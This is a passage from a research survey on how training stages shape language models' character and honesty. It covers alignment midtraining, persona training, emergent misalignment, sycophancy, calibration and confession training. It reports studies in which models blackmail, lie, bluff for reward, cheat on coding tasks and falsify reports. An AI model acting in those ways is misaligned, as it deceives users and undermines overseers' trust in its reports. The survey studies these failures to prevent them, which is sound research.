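All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO on Olmo 3's data. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model trained on the aligned documents 9%. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25, so roughly 70% of the effect persisted, although the prompts differed between the two measurements. The gap narrowed mainly because the ordinary model improved, but post-training also slightly raised misalignment in the model trained on the aligned documents. Tice and colleagues attribute this rise to the post-training safety data, which dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language rather than deception or power-seeking.

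Starting early made only a small difference. When Tice and colleagues added the aligned documents only in the last 1% of base training, the final misalignment rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they included the documents throughout. The late version used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

### Why OpenAI found so little effect

The OpenAI experiment with an o4-mini-sized model used the documents from this study and got a much weaker result. The midtraining data consisted only of 230,000 of these documents, about 340 million tokens. One run used the aligned documents, another used the misaligned ones, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

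On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were small. On most of the chat tests, including one for deception built from real ChatGPT conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly, and both behaved at least as well as the model trained on neither. The misaligned documents led to better scores on one test of concern for human well-being, while the aligned documents did better on blackmail, as expected.

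Kutasov and colleagues found much more lasting effects with Claude. Documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories of well-behaved AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories did not involve blackmail. As mentioned earlier, such gains also lasted through reinforcement learning, in runs on a smaller Claude model that targeted harmlessness. The designs differ in several ways at once:

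| Study | Documents | Training afterward | Where the documents clearly helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Explanations of a specification | Demonstrations of the same specification | Agentic misalignment |
| Constitutional midtraining | Explanations of a constitution | SFT, then school mathematics | Safety questions, blackmail |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution and fiction | SFT, then reinforcement learning on harmlessness | Blackmail and similar dilemmas |
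| Tice and colleagues | Scenes of AIs making good choices | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | Multiple-choice questions |
| OpenAI | The same scenes | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning, with no safety data | Multiple-choice questions, blackmail |

The results from OpenAI and from Tice and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. Both found an effect on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. OpenAI found no effect on agentic tests, but the 6.9-billion-parameter models used by Tice and colleagues were too weak for those tests. OpenAI's models also started with far higher scores on the multiple-choice questions, which left less room for improvement.

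The disagreement with Anthropic's results is harder to explain. Matching demonstrations probably helped the Qwen models, but they can't fully explain it, because Claude's blackmail rate fell with only generic conversations after the documents. The other possible explanations are the documents themselves and the reinforcement learning. Explanations of why an AI should behave well may generalize further than scenes in which it does. OpenAI's pipeline was also the only one with extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning and nothing to reinforce good conduct. The reinforcement learning seems the likelier cause, partly because it also weakened the charter documents' effect in the dispatch experiment. Using constitutional documents in OpenAI's pipeline would test this directly.

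### Has anyone put the principles last?

None of these studies trained its finished model on principle documents last. Baines and colleagues came closest, in a side experiment on Gemma 3 12B that moved the documents to 90% of the way through instruction tuning, but the rest of the instruction data and all the dispatch demonstrations still came afterward. No study swapped the order of the documents and the demonstrations either, so the gains might come from having both kinds of data, regardless of order.

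One argument for training on documents late is that less training remains to erase their effect. In an exploratory experiment on compassion toward animals, a model trained on 3,000 documents scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning, compared with 40% for instruction-tuning approaches. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

But training on documents after SFT can damage what the model has already learned about conversation. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its good traits and on conversations that displayed them. The documents improved results on most of the safety tests, though the conversations were more dependable. Early attempts at midtraining often caused severe losses of ability. The researchers suspect that starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, because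 documents added after SFT could make the model forget how to chat or call tools, but they did not test this separately.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader argued that a model should learn its specification before it has any identity, because otherwise it might conclude that its developers want to see certain traits and play along for the time being. One of the researchers replied that the method normally comes before any chat training, but that the agentic misalignment tests had used models that were already instruction-tuned. The Qwen results therefore show that the method can work on a model with an established identity. They don't show whether the model was playing along, because a model that was would also have a low misalignment rate.

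## Character training as a stage, and how long its effects last

Anthropic introduced character training with Claude 3 in 2024, aiming for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Amanda Askell, who worked on Claude's character, said that Claude wrote questions relevant to a trait, answered them, and ranked its answers by how well they fit the trait (quoted in Lambert, *Crafting Model Character and Products*). Companies have published few other details, so much of the evidence about character training as a separate stage comes from a single open method.

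*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The models' developers had already post-trained them, so character training was the last stage.

### From a list of traits to a character

Maiya and colleagues wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas. The humorous persona, for example, is "not afraid to gently tease". Others are sarcastic, poetic, sycophantic, loving or deliberately misaligned.

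The training starts with DPO. A stronger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, is given the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The student model answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains the student to favor the teacher's answers over its own, so it learns to behave as if the constitution were in its prompt.

After DPO, the student generates text about itself and is then trained on that text with SFT. The text includes 10,000 self-reflections, written in response to requests such as one for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. One Llama model with a nonchalant persona wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight principles it lived by. Such texts can add details that the constitution doesn't specify and that rarely come up in ordinary answers.

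DPO comes first because the model needs to have the character before it writes the SFT data. If Llama wrote its biography before DPO, it would probably describe an ordinary assistant. A developer could run SFT first by putting the constitution in the prompt while the model writes, but Maiya and colleagues didn't test that order. They also didn't replace the reflections with the same amount of other in-character data, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from reflection itself.

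### How strongly the character shows

To measure persona strength, Maiya and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict which of the 11 personas an answer came from. They report its F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that are correct with the share of each persona's answers that it identifies. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.09.

In one test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more." This setup encourages the trained model to continue as an ordinary assistant. A judge model also compared the coherence of answers from before and after the SFT stage.

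| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after DPO | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after DPO and SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Judge found the final model more coherent than the DPO checkpoint | 77% | 75% | 88% |

SFT helped most on Qwen, where DPO had worked least well. Lambert (2025) observes in *Opening the black box of character training* that Qwen's existing personality is harder to edit out than Llama's or Gemma's.

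The classifier mostly detects writing style. To study preferences, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and had a judge infer the choice from its answer. They turned 25,000 of these choices into chess-style Elo ratings for about 150 traits. The average rank correlation between the three models' ratings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. A short final stage therefore overrode many of the differences in character left by earlier training. However, the judge was also the teacher model, which may have made the agreement look stronger.

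Maiya and colleagues report that only the misaligned persona noticeably reduced performance on standard benchmarks. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with the flourishing persona. Warm personas can reduce accuracy, but that may not explain the drop with the flourishing persona, whose constitution calls for candor and hard truths. Llama's and Gemma's scores changed by at most three points with either persona, so the loss may be specific to Qwen.

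### From chat to tool use

In 2026, a researcher reran the released models in chat and then tested ten of the personas as agents, leaving out the misaligned one. Each model used simulated tools to complete a task and then sent an email, and Maiya and colleagues' classifier judged the email's text.

In chat, the F1 scores were 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. In the emails, they ranged from 0.29 to 0.55. Checkpoints from before the SFT stage scored 0.18 to 0.26 in the emails, so training on self-reflections helped outside chat too.

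The researcher's explanation is that the character depends partly on the chat format in which the model learned it. In a follow-up test, the models drafted emails without the agentic instructions and tools. This showed that most of the gap came from the agentic setup and a smaller part from the email format. But the classifier was trained only on chat answers, so it may have missed personas that come across differently in an email. Dropping jokes may also be appropriate when a model writes on someone's behalf. The weights were the same in both tests, so the gap is a failure to generalize rather than forgetting.

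Some traits carry over better. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote constitutions for an agent that prefers modest, reliable gains to long shots. They trained models by on-policy distillation on open-ended questions about risky decisions. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model that was given the constitution. They then tested the students in four unfamiliar formats, one of which required a tool call. The best students from two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on examples in the original benchmark's format. On two Gemma models, however, the example-trained models did as well or better.

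A trait that determines which option a model chooses may survive a change of format more easily than a writing style does. The training method may also explain the difference, since Dhoot and colleagues used on-policy distillation instead of DPO and SFT. Their figures are for the best of 12 constitutions, which makes the method look more reliable than it would be in a single attempt. The training also made all four models more inclined to favor immediate rewards.

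### Side effects on other traits

Teaching one trait can change others. *Side Effects of Character Training* measured this on Qwen 2.5 7B with EigenBench, a method in which models judge one another. The models answer moral dilemmas, and a model acting as judge decides which of two answers better fits a constitution. Judges that score well themselves get more weight. If $t_j$ is model $j$'s final share of the trust and $N$ is the number of models, its score is

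$$\text{Elo}_j = 1500 + 400\log_{10}(N t_j).$$

The study scored each of the 11 personas on all 11 constitutions. Training raised the score on the intended trait by 156 points on average, which corresponds to multiplying the share of trust by about 2.5. The gains ranged from 15 points for goodness to 241 for sycophancy.

Training on any persona except goodness, even the loving one, lowered the goodness score. The goodness constitution, which Maiya and colleagues call flourishing, favors direct and honest answers, so this is some evidence that a later persona can weaken honesty. They attribute the drop to Qwen's earlier training: its developers had already made it helpful, harmless and honest, so its score could fall much further than it could rise. The earlier argument about curvature also implies that the score would fall.

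The sarcastic persona raised the misalignment score by 140 points, compared with 115 for the misaligned persona. A prompt telling Qwen to be sarcastic had no such effect. These scores may be unreliable, because a misaligned model may be a poor judge of misalignment.

The study also followed the loving persona through training. Much of the gain in its loving score came during DPO, and some intermediate checkpoints scored higher than the last DPO checkpoint. SFT then raised the score to its peak. Goodness had already fallen during DPO. According to an appendix, the comparison of all 11 personas used checkpoints from the end of DPO, so SFT on self-reflections may not have caused the side effects, though it might have changed them.

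Finally, the study tested the trained models with prompts that called for a different character. Training explained 95% of the variation in loving scores but only 43% of the variation in misalignment scores, and the prompt explained the rest. A loving prompt undid most of the misaligned persona's behavior. Here, a character trained late was much harder to change with a prompt if it agreed with the developer's earlier training than if it opposed it. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in their opinion experiments, where the preferences that reversed earlier training were the hardest to shift with a prompt.

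### Identity training before or after misalignment training

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad behavior, such as giving dangerous medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to recognize its own writing protects against this. They placed the same identity training before the harmful stage in some runs and after it in others, making the study one of the few direct tests of stage order.

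The identity training showed the model an article and two summaries, one its own and one by Claude, and trained the model to pick its own. The comparison models were trained on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions. Each dataset had 2,000 examples. Tagade et al. averaged four measures of misalignment, including errors on TruthfulQA and willingness to frame a colleague.

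When the harmless training came last, its content hardly mattered on GPT-4.1. The harmful stage had raised average misalignment from 0.03 to 0.49, and all four kinds of harmless training lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08. Self-recognition training left the most errors on TruthfulQA (25%, compared with 12–15% for the others), and on Qwen2.5 32B it was the least effective overall. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had found that 200 harmless examples could fully suppress misalignment learned from insecure code. Recovery therefore doesn't seem to require identity training.

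When the harmless training came first, its content mattered more. On GPT-4.1, all four kinds reduced average misalignment, but only self-recognition improved all four measures. Training on correct financial or medical advice led to more errors on TruthfulQA. On Qwen, training on correct advice first worsened the later effects of risky financial advice. Self-recognition never made misalignment substantially worse on any model or dataset, though it was not always the best protection.

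Tagade and colleagues conclude that self-recognition training strengthens the model's existing character. Some evidence supports this. Training with randomly assigned labels, which should confuse the model about its own writing, increased misalignment whether it came before or after the harmful stage. But *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier account of the experiments, suggests another explanation. Using the same system prompt in both stages made self-recognition training better at reversing misalignment but worse at preventing it. The researchers suggested that when the prompts differed, the harmful stage had mainly altered a decoy identity tied to the self-recognition prompt. If so, part of the protection came from the mismatch between prompts rather than from a stronger character.

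### Character drift during other training

Most later training is not aimed at character but can still change it. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on subjects such as mathematics and law using six training objectives, then measured how closely the models' answers matched those of Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic personalities. They did not train a persona first, so the results concern drift in the character the models already had.

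| Objective | How it differs from ordinary SFT | Drift at 400,000–800,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | Clear, and the largest |
| DPO | Compares preferred and rejected answers | Clear |
| Inoculation prompting | Some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behavior, so that the model does not adopt it by default | Clear, close to SFT |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Adds a marker for safe or unsafe answers | Reduced but not eliminated |
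| ORPO | Adds a term that favors preferred over rejected answers | Not significant |
| KL-regularized | Penalizes moving away from the starting model | Not significant |

With less training, the changes were mostly within the margin of error. ORPO may have caused less drift partly because the model learned less. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the ORPO model's accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting. The DPO result is also hard to interpret because the loss printed in the paper has no reference model. If the code leaves it out too, the result doesn't apply to standard DPO.

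Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may also weaken a model's character. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that this training made task performance less dependent on the persona in the prompt but could make a model worse at staying in character. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that traits mostly persisted or faded over repeated rounds of SFT on synthetic data, but that repeated DPO could amplify them. Restarting each round from the base model prevented the amplification.

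In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested the harder case, in which later rewards oppose the character. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on constitutions that called for honesty, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, using synthetic documents, then SFT, then reinforcement learning with a judge. The model's rate of lying on the MASK test fell after the first two stages but returned almost to its original level after reinforcement learning, even though the judge rewarded adherence to the constitution. Honesty gains can therefore disappear even within character training.

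Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded some models for answering harmful requests written in a particular style. Halfway through, the character-trained models complied with 60% of these requests, while the original model, given the same training, complied with 82%. By the end, the rates differed little. Training a character without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so the rule itself doesn't explain the delay.

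The character lasted longer in behavior that the new rewards did not target. Lying increased in the original model but barely changed in the character-trained ones. When a different run rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the character-trained models learned to cheat at coding but still cheated about half as often as the original model on simple text tasks.

### A separate stage or persona data throughout

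A separate character stage is easier to inspect and revise because the developer can compare the checkpoints before and after it, or rewrite the constitution without repeating the rest of post-training. Maiya and colleagues produced a recognizable character in chat with a short final stage. But if the character stage comes last, no later training can correct its side effects. The email results also suggest that chat data alone is not enough for agents.

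The argument for mixing persona data into every stage is that any stage can change the model's character, so each should also help maintain it. One researcher who argued for this on LessWrong said their impression was that Anthropic's models had the best character because the company worked on it throughout training.

Character training can start during pretraining, though this may not be enough to protect a model from later harmful fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits, identified early in pretraining, could still steer the model after post-training, though DPO suppressed them more than other stages did. But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmful data, all of them developed emergent misalignment, including those pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI.

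Tagade and colleagues provide the best direct evidence for mixing. Training on unpopular artistic preferences made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned. Adding the model's descriptions of itself to the training data reduced this misalignment more than adding ordinary instruction data or using inoculation prompting. The descriptions made up at most a third of the data. The method worked less well for training on insecure code, which had left the model's account of its own identity largely intact.

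Khursheed and colleagues had a less encouraging result. They devoted about a quarter of their coding reinforcement learning to questions on the constitution, but this did not reduce cheating. The questions were single-turn conversations, whereas the coding tasks required many steps with tools, so persona data may need to match the format of the stage it is meant to protect. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool definitions to harmlessness training improved Claude's behavior as an agent.

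No published experiment has compared training a model on persona data in a separate stage with spreading the same data across the other stages. Such a comparison would need to hold the total amount of data fixed and test the models both in chat and with tools, since a final chat stage could produce better results in chat but worse results in agentic work.

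## What later character and preference training does to honesty

A model can be honest in one respect and not in another. It might know many facts but sound certain when it is guessing, or answer correctly until the user objects. Later training can change these parts of honesty separately, so each one needs its own measure:

| Part of honesty | Measure |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Share of wrong answers on tests such as TruthfulQA |
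| Calibration (confidence that matches accuracy) | Expected calibration error |
| Resistance to a mistaken user | Share of correct answers that the model abandons when the user objects |
| Truthful reports about itself | Correlation between how the model says it would behave and how it does behave |

To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, the error is

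$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|.$$

A model that is always 95% confident but right only 70% of the time has an error of 0.25.

Giving in to a mistaken user is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "That's wrong!", and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

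If a model becomes less honest after a later stage, that stage may have overwritten its honesty, or may have added an incentive that outweighs it while the model can still tell what is true. The model may also never have firmly learned to be honest. Testing the checkpoint from before the later stage helps rule out this last explanation.

### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five chat models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep the content and factual accuracy unchanged. They then trained the models on these conversations with SFT, after the developers had finished their own post-training.

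The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, well below the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The size of the effect also depended on what else the user wrote:

| Added to the question | Extra errors in the warm models (percentage points) |
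|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| An incorrect belief | 11.0 |
| An incorrect belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

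Training for warmth seems to have made the models favor warmth over accuracy without erasing their knowledge. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Prompting the original models to be warm caused some of the same errors, though less consistently. The original models also made more errors when users stated false beliefs, so their resistance to those beliefs was never very firm.

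Warmth training does not always reduce accuracy this much. In Maiya and colleagues' experiments, training on the loving persona clearly lowered TruthfulQA scores in only one of three models.

### Warm answers to disagreeable users

One possible cause is that warm answers in ordinary conversations usually go along with what the user wants. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) tried to break this link by rewriting both sides of the training conversations. The users were given the less agreeable persona, with messages that were blunt, skeptical and resistant to social pressure, while the assistant's answers were made warm and calming, so the model still learned to be warm.

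This training reduced harmful compliance in all four models tested, on both sets of harmful prompts. After correcting for multiple comparisons, its advantage over ordinary warmth training was statistically significant on both sets for Llama 3.1 8B, on one for SmolLM3 3B, and on neither for Qwen or Mistral. Rewriting only the users' messages also improved safety but left two models less warm than before.

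These results suggest that warmth doesn't have to outweigh safety if the data includes warm answers that don't simply go along with the user. But Cheung and Yang did not test sycophancy or accuracy on questions like those Ibrahim and colleagues used, so it isn't clear whether their method would prevent those errors. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

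### How a preference for agreement enters the reward

Preference training can affect honesty more directly because it rewards what raters like. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a preference reaches the model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older form of preference optimization.)

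A reward model learns whether to favor agreement with a user's false claim from pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them. If raters choose the agreeing answer with probability $P$, the log-odds are $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. Shapira and colleagues proved that an ideal reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds are positive. This average can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if they favor agreement by 60 to 40 in nine pairs but reject it by 99 to 1 in a tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward model favors correction.

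Optimization then strengthens whichever kind of answer the reward favors. Let $p$ be the starting model's chance of agreeing with the false belief, and let $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ be the averages of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over agreeing and correcting answers. The chance of agreement changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}.$$

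If the reward for agreeing is one point higher and $\beta = 1$, as in the earlier flattery example, preference training takes a model that agrees 10% of the time to about 23%, but takes one that agrees 0.1% of the time to less than 0.3%. So preference training does much less damage if earlier stages have taught the model to correct users consistently.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake. For each of many prompts containing a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on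 the others.

Raters can similarly reward unjustified confidence, since they may not be able to tell a confident wrong answer from a correct one. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF could make models better at convincing people their answers were correct without making the answers more accurate.

### When pleasing the user outweighs the truth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a strong incentive of this kind by comparing Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants for users who wanted a particular feature, such as a high screen resolution. The assistant's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unclear.

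Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature at these rates, in percent:

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| The information was missing | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

To find out whether the model had become confused about the facts, Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about them. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to a statement being true, and let $y$ be 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

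$$\text{BI} = 1 - |\text{corr}(p, y)|.$$

The index is near 0 when the model's claims depend closely on its apparent beliefs and near 1 when they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The model's beliefs still seemed to track the truth, but its claims followed them less closely, which suggests that a new incentive outweighed honesty. However, the index relies on multiple-choice answers, which measure belief only indirectly.

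The shopping test closely matched what the training rewarded. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, RLHF increased four kinds of misleading language by only 8 to 10 points each.

A later OpenAI model showed a similar sensitivity to incentives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes training checkpoints from the development of o3 on documents saying either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. A late checkpoint was more willing to falsify reports and break promises after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task.

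### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Preference training gets much of the blame for sycophancy, but Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most of it was already there. They tested three open models at every major checkpoint, using three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer after rebuttals, agreeing with the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image when giving advice. The rates, in percent, were:

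| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
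| Self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Self-image | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Self-image | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. SFT usually had a larger effect, reducing sycophancy on rebuttals but increasing it on the other two tests. So for the most part, these models had never firmly learned to resist the user.

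Yang and colleagues also report that the SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score measured after preference training. This figure is less impressive for opinions, because the model chose between two options and would agree about half the time by chance. The largest later increase was also in opinions, when Olmo 3 was trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

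Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference training on Olmo 3 7B. The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through reinforcement learning. The difference from Yang and colleagues' result probably comes from the tests. Blank and colleagues asked questions the model could answer and then raised short objections, whereas Yang and colleagues' rebuttals escalated to detailed arguments with citations. The SFT checkpoint may have resisted simple objections but not persuasive arguments, and DPO then weakened that resistance. That would be partial overwriting, although we can't tell from these rates whether the old behavior was gone or only suppressed.

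The DPO data contained almost no conversations in which a user disputed a fact, and none in which the preferred answer wrongly gave in. The sycophancy seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, and the larger model was 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer. DPO trains a model to become more like the source of the preferred answers and less like the source of the rejected ones, so it can pass on a difference between them even if no single pair shows it. Across 15 DPO runs with different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

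Preference training can also reduce sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues trained on these Qwen pairs alone, the sycophancy rate was 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%, compared with 12% after SFT. But a model that never changed its answers would also score well on this test, so researchers should check that the model still accepts valid corrections.

### Calibration after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

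OpenAI reported that GPT-4's calibration worsened during post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this as part of a wider pattern, which it attributes partly to tests that give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. On such a test, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know".

Newer experiments show that the training objective also affects calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes training Qwen3 4B on the same correct answers with different methods. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

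The loss functions compared earlier help explain why. A model minimizes the SFT loss by matching the proportions in the data, but minimizes the DPO loss by exaggerating them. If 70% of the examples favor one answer and 30% another, and $\beta = 0.05$ as in this experiment, fully minimizing the DPO loss would make an initially undecided model favor the first answer by more than 20 million to 1. Real training stops well before that but still pushes the model toward overconfidence.

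Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO on mathematics problems raised Qwen3 8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the paper's measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. "Overwritten" describes this case better than it describes the shopping assistants, because calibration is a property of the model's probabilities and these methods change those probabilities directly.

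Later training can also improve calibration if the objective rewards it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) used DPO on pairs that corrected mismatches between the model's confidence and its accuracy. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) changed the reinforcement learning objective to account for calibration. This prevented the usual decline in calibration and matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy.

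### Rewarding honest work before rewarding bluffs

None of these studies reversed the order of whole stages, for example by training a model to be warm before preference training in some runs and after it in others. The closest experiment, in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), changed what came before a reward that encouraged bluffing.

They gave a 3-billion-weight Qwen model logic puzzles that asked whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. The model earned a reward $b$ for answering "yes" without a valid proof. If it answered "no" and listed everything that did follow, it earned a larger reward $r$, but only if a program accepted the list. When the correct answer was "no", a false "yes" was therefore a bluff that always paid. If a fraction $p$ of the honest attempts succeed, honesty pays better on average when

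$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

The starting model succeeded in 66% of its honest attempts, and the reward for a successful honest attempt, $r$, was 1.39 times the reward for bluffing, $b$. The average reward for honesty was therefore only 0.92 times the reward for bluffing. During GRPO, the share of honest answers on these puzzles fell from 94% to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to between 20% and 47% by the end.

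Bottman and Oblomkov first trained another copy with a scheme that only rewarded answers the program could verify. Its success rate on honest attempts rose to 77%, so with the same $r$ and $b$, honesty now yielded 1.07 times as much reward as bluffing. When they switched this copy to the reward that had caused the collapse, it stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs and ended between 78% and 82%.

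The earlier stage seems to have protected honesty partly by making the model good enough at the task to earn reward through honest work. Without a commitment to honesty as well, the model might still bluff if the reward for bluffing were larger. The experiment does not isolate the effect of order, because the protected copy also had 200 extra steps of training and no run put the bluffing reward before the verified reward.

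On a simpler version of the puzzles, classifiers trained on the model's internal activity from before reinforcement learning could still tell true statements from false ones after the model's honesty had collapsed. This supports the explanation that the reward outweighed honesty but did not erase the model's internal representation of the correct answer.

### Training models to confess

Truthful self-reports may be the part of honesty that models learn least firmly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct predictions of their own behavior correlated with their actual behavior at only 0.04 on average, and the models understated their harmful behavior.

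In OpenAI's confession training, the model follows its main answer with a second message reporting any misbehavior, and a separate reward scores only the honesty of that report. A model that cheats on a coding task could therefore keep its reward for the task and also earn the reward for admitting it cheated. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the trained models rarely failed to report misbehavior. In related work, models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also became more likely to reveal hidden goals. These results suggest that later training can add a kind of honesty that earlier stages did not firmly teach, though training a model to report its misbehavior doesn't necessarily make its main answers more honest.

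*Split Personality Training* gives the honest persona its own small set of added weights. These are switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the persona can neither worsen that answer nor make it more honest.

Confessions can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A reward for confessions therefore has to penalize false admissions as well as false denials.

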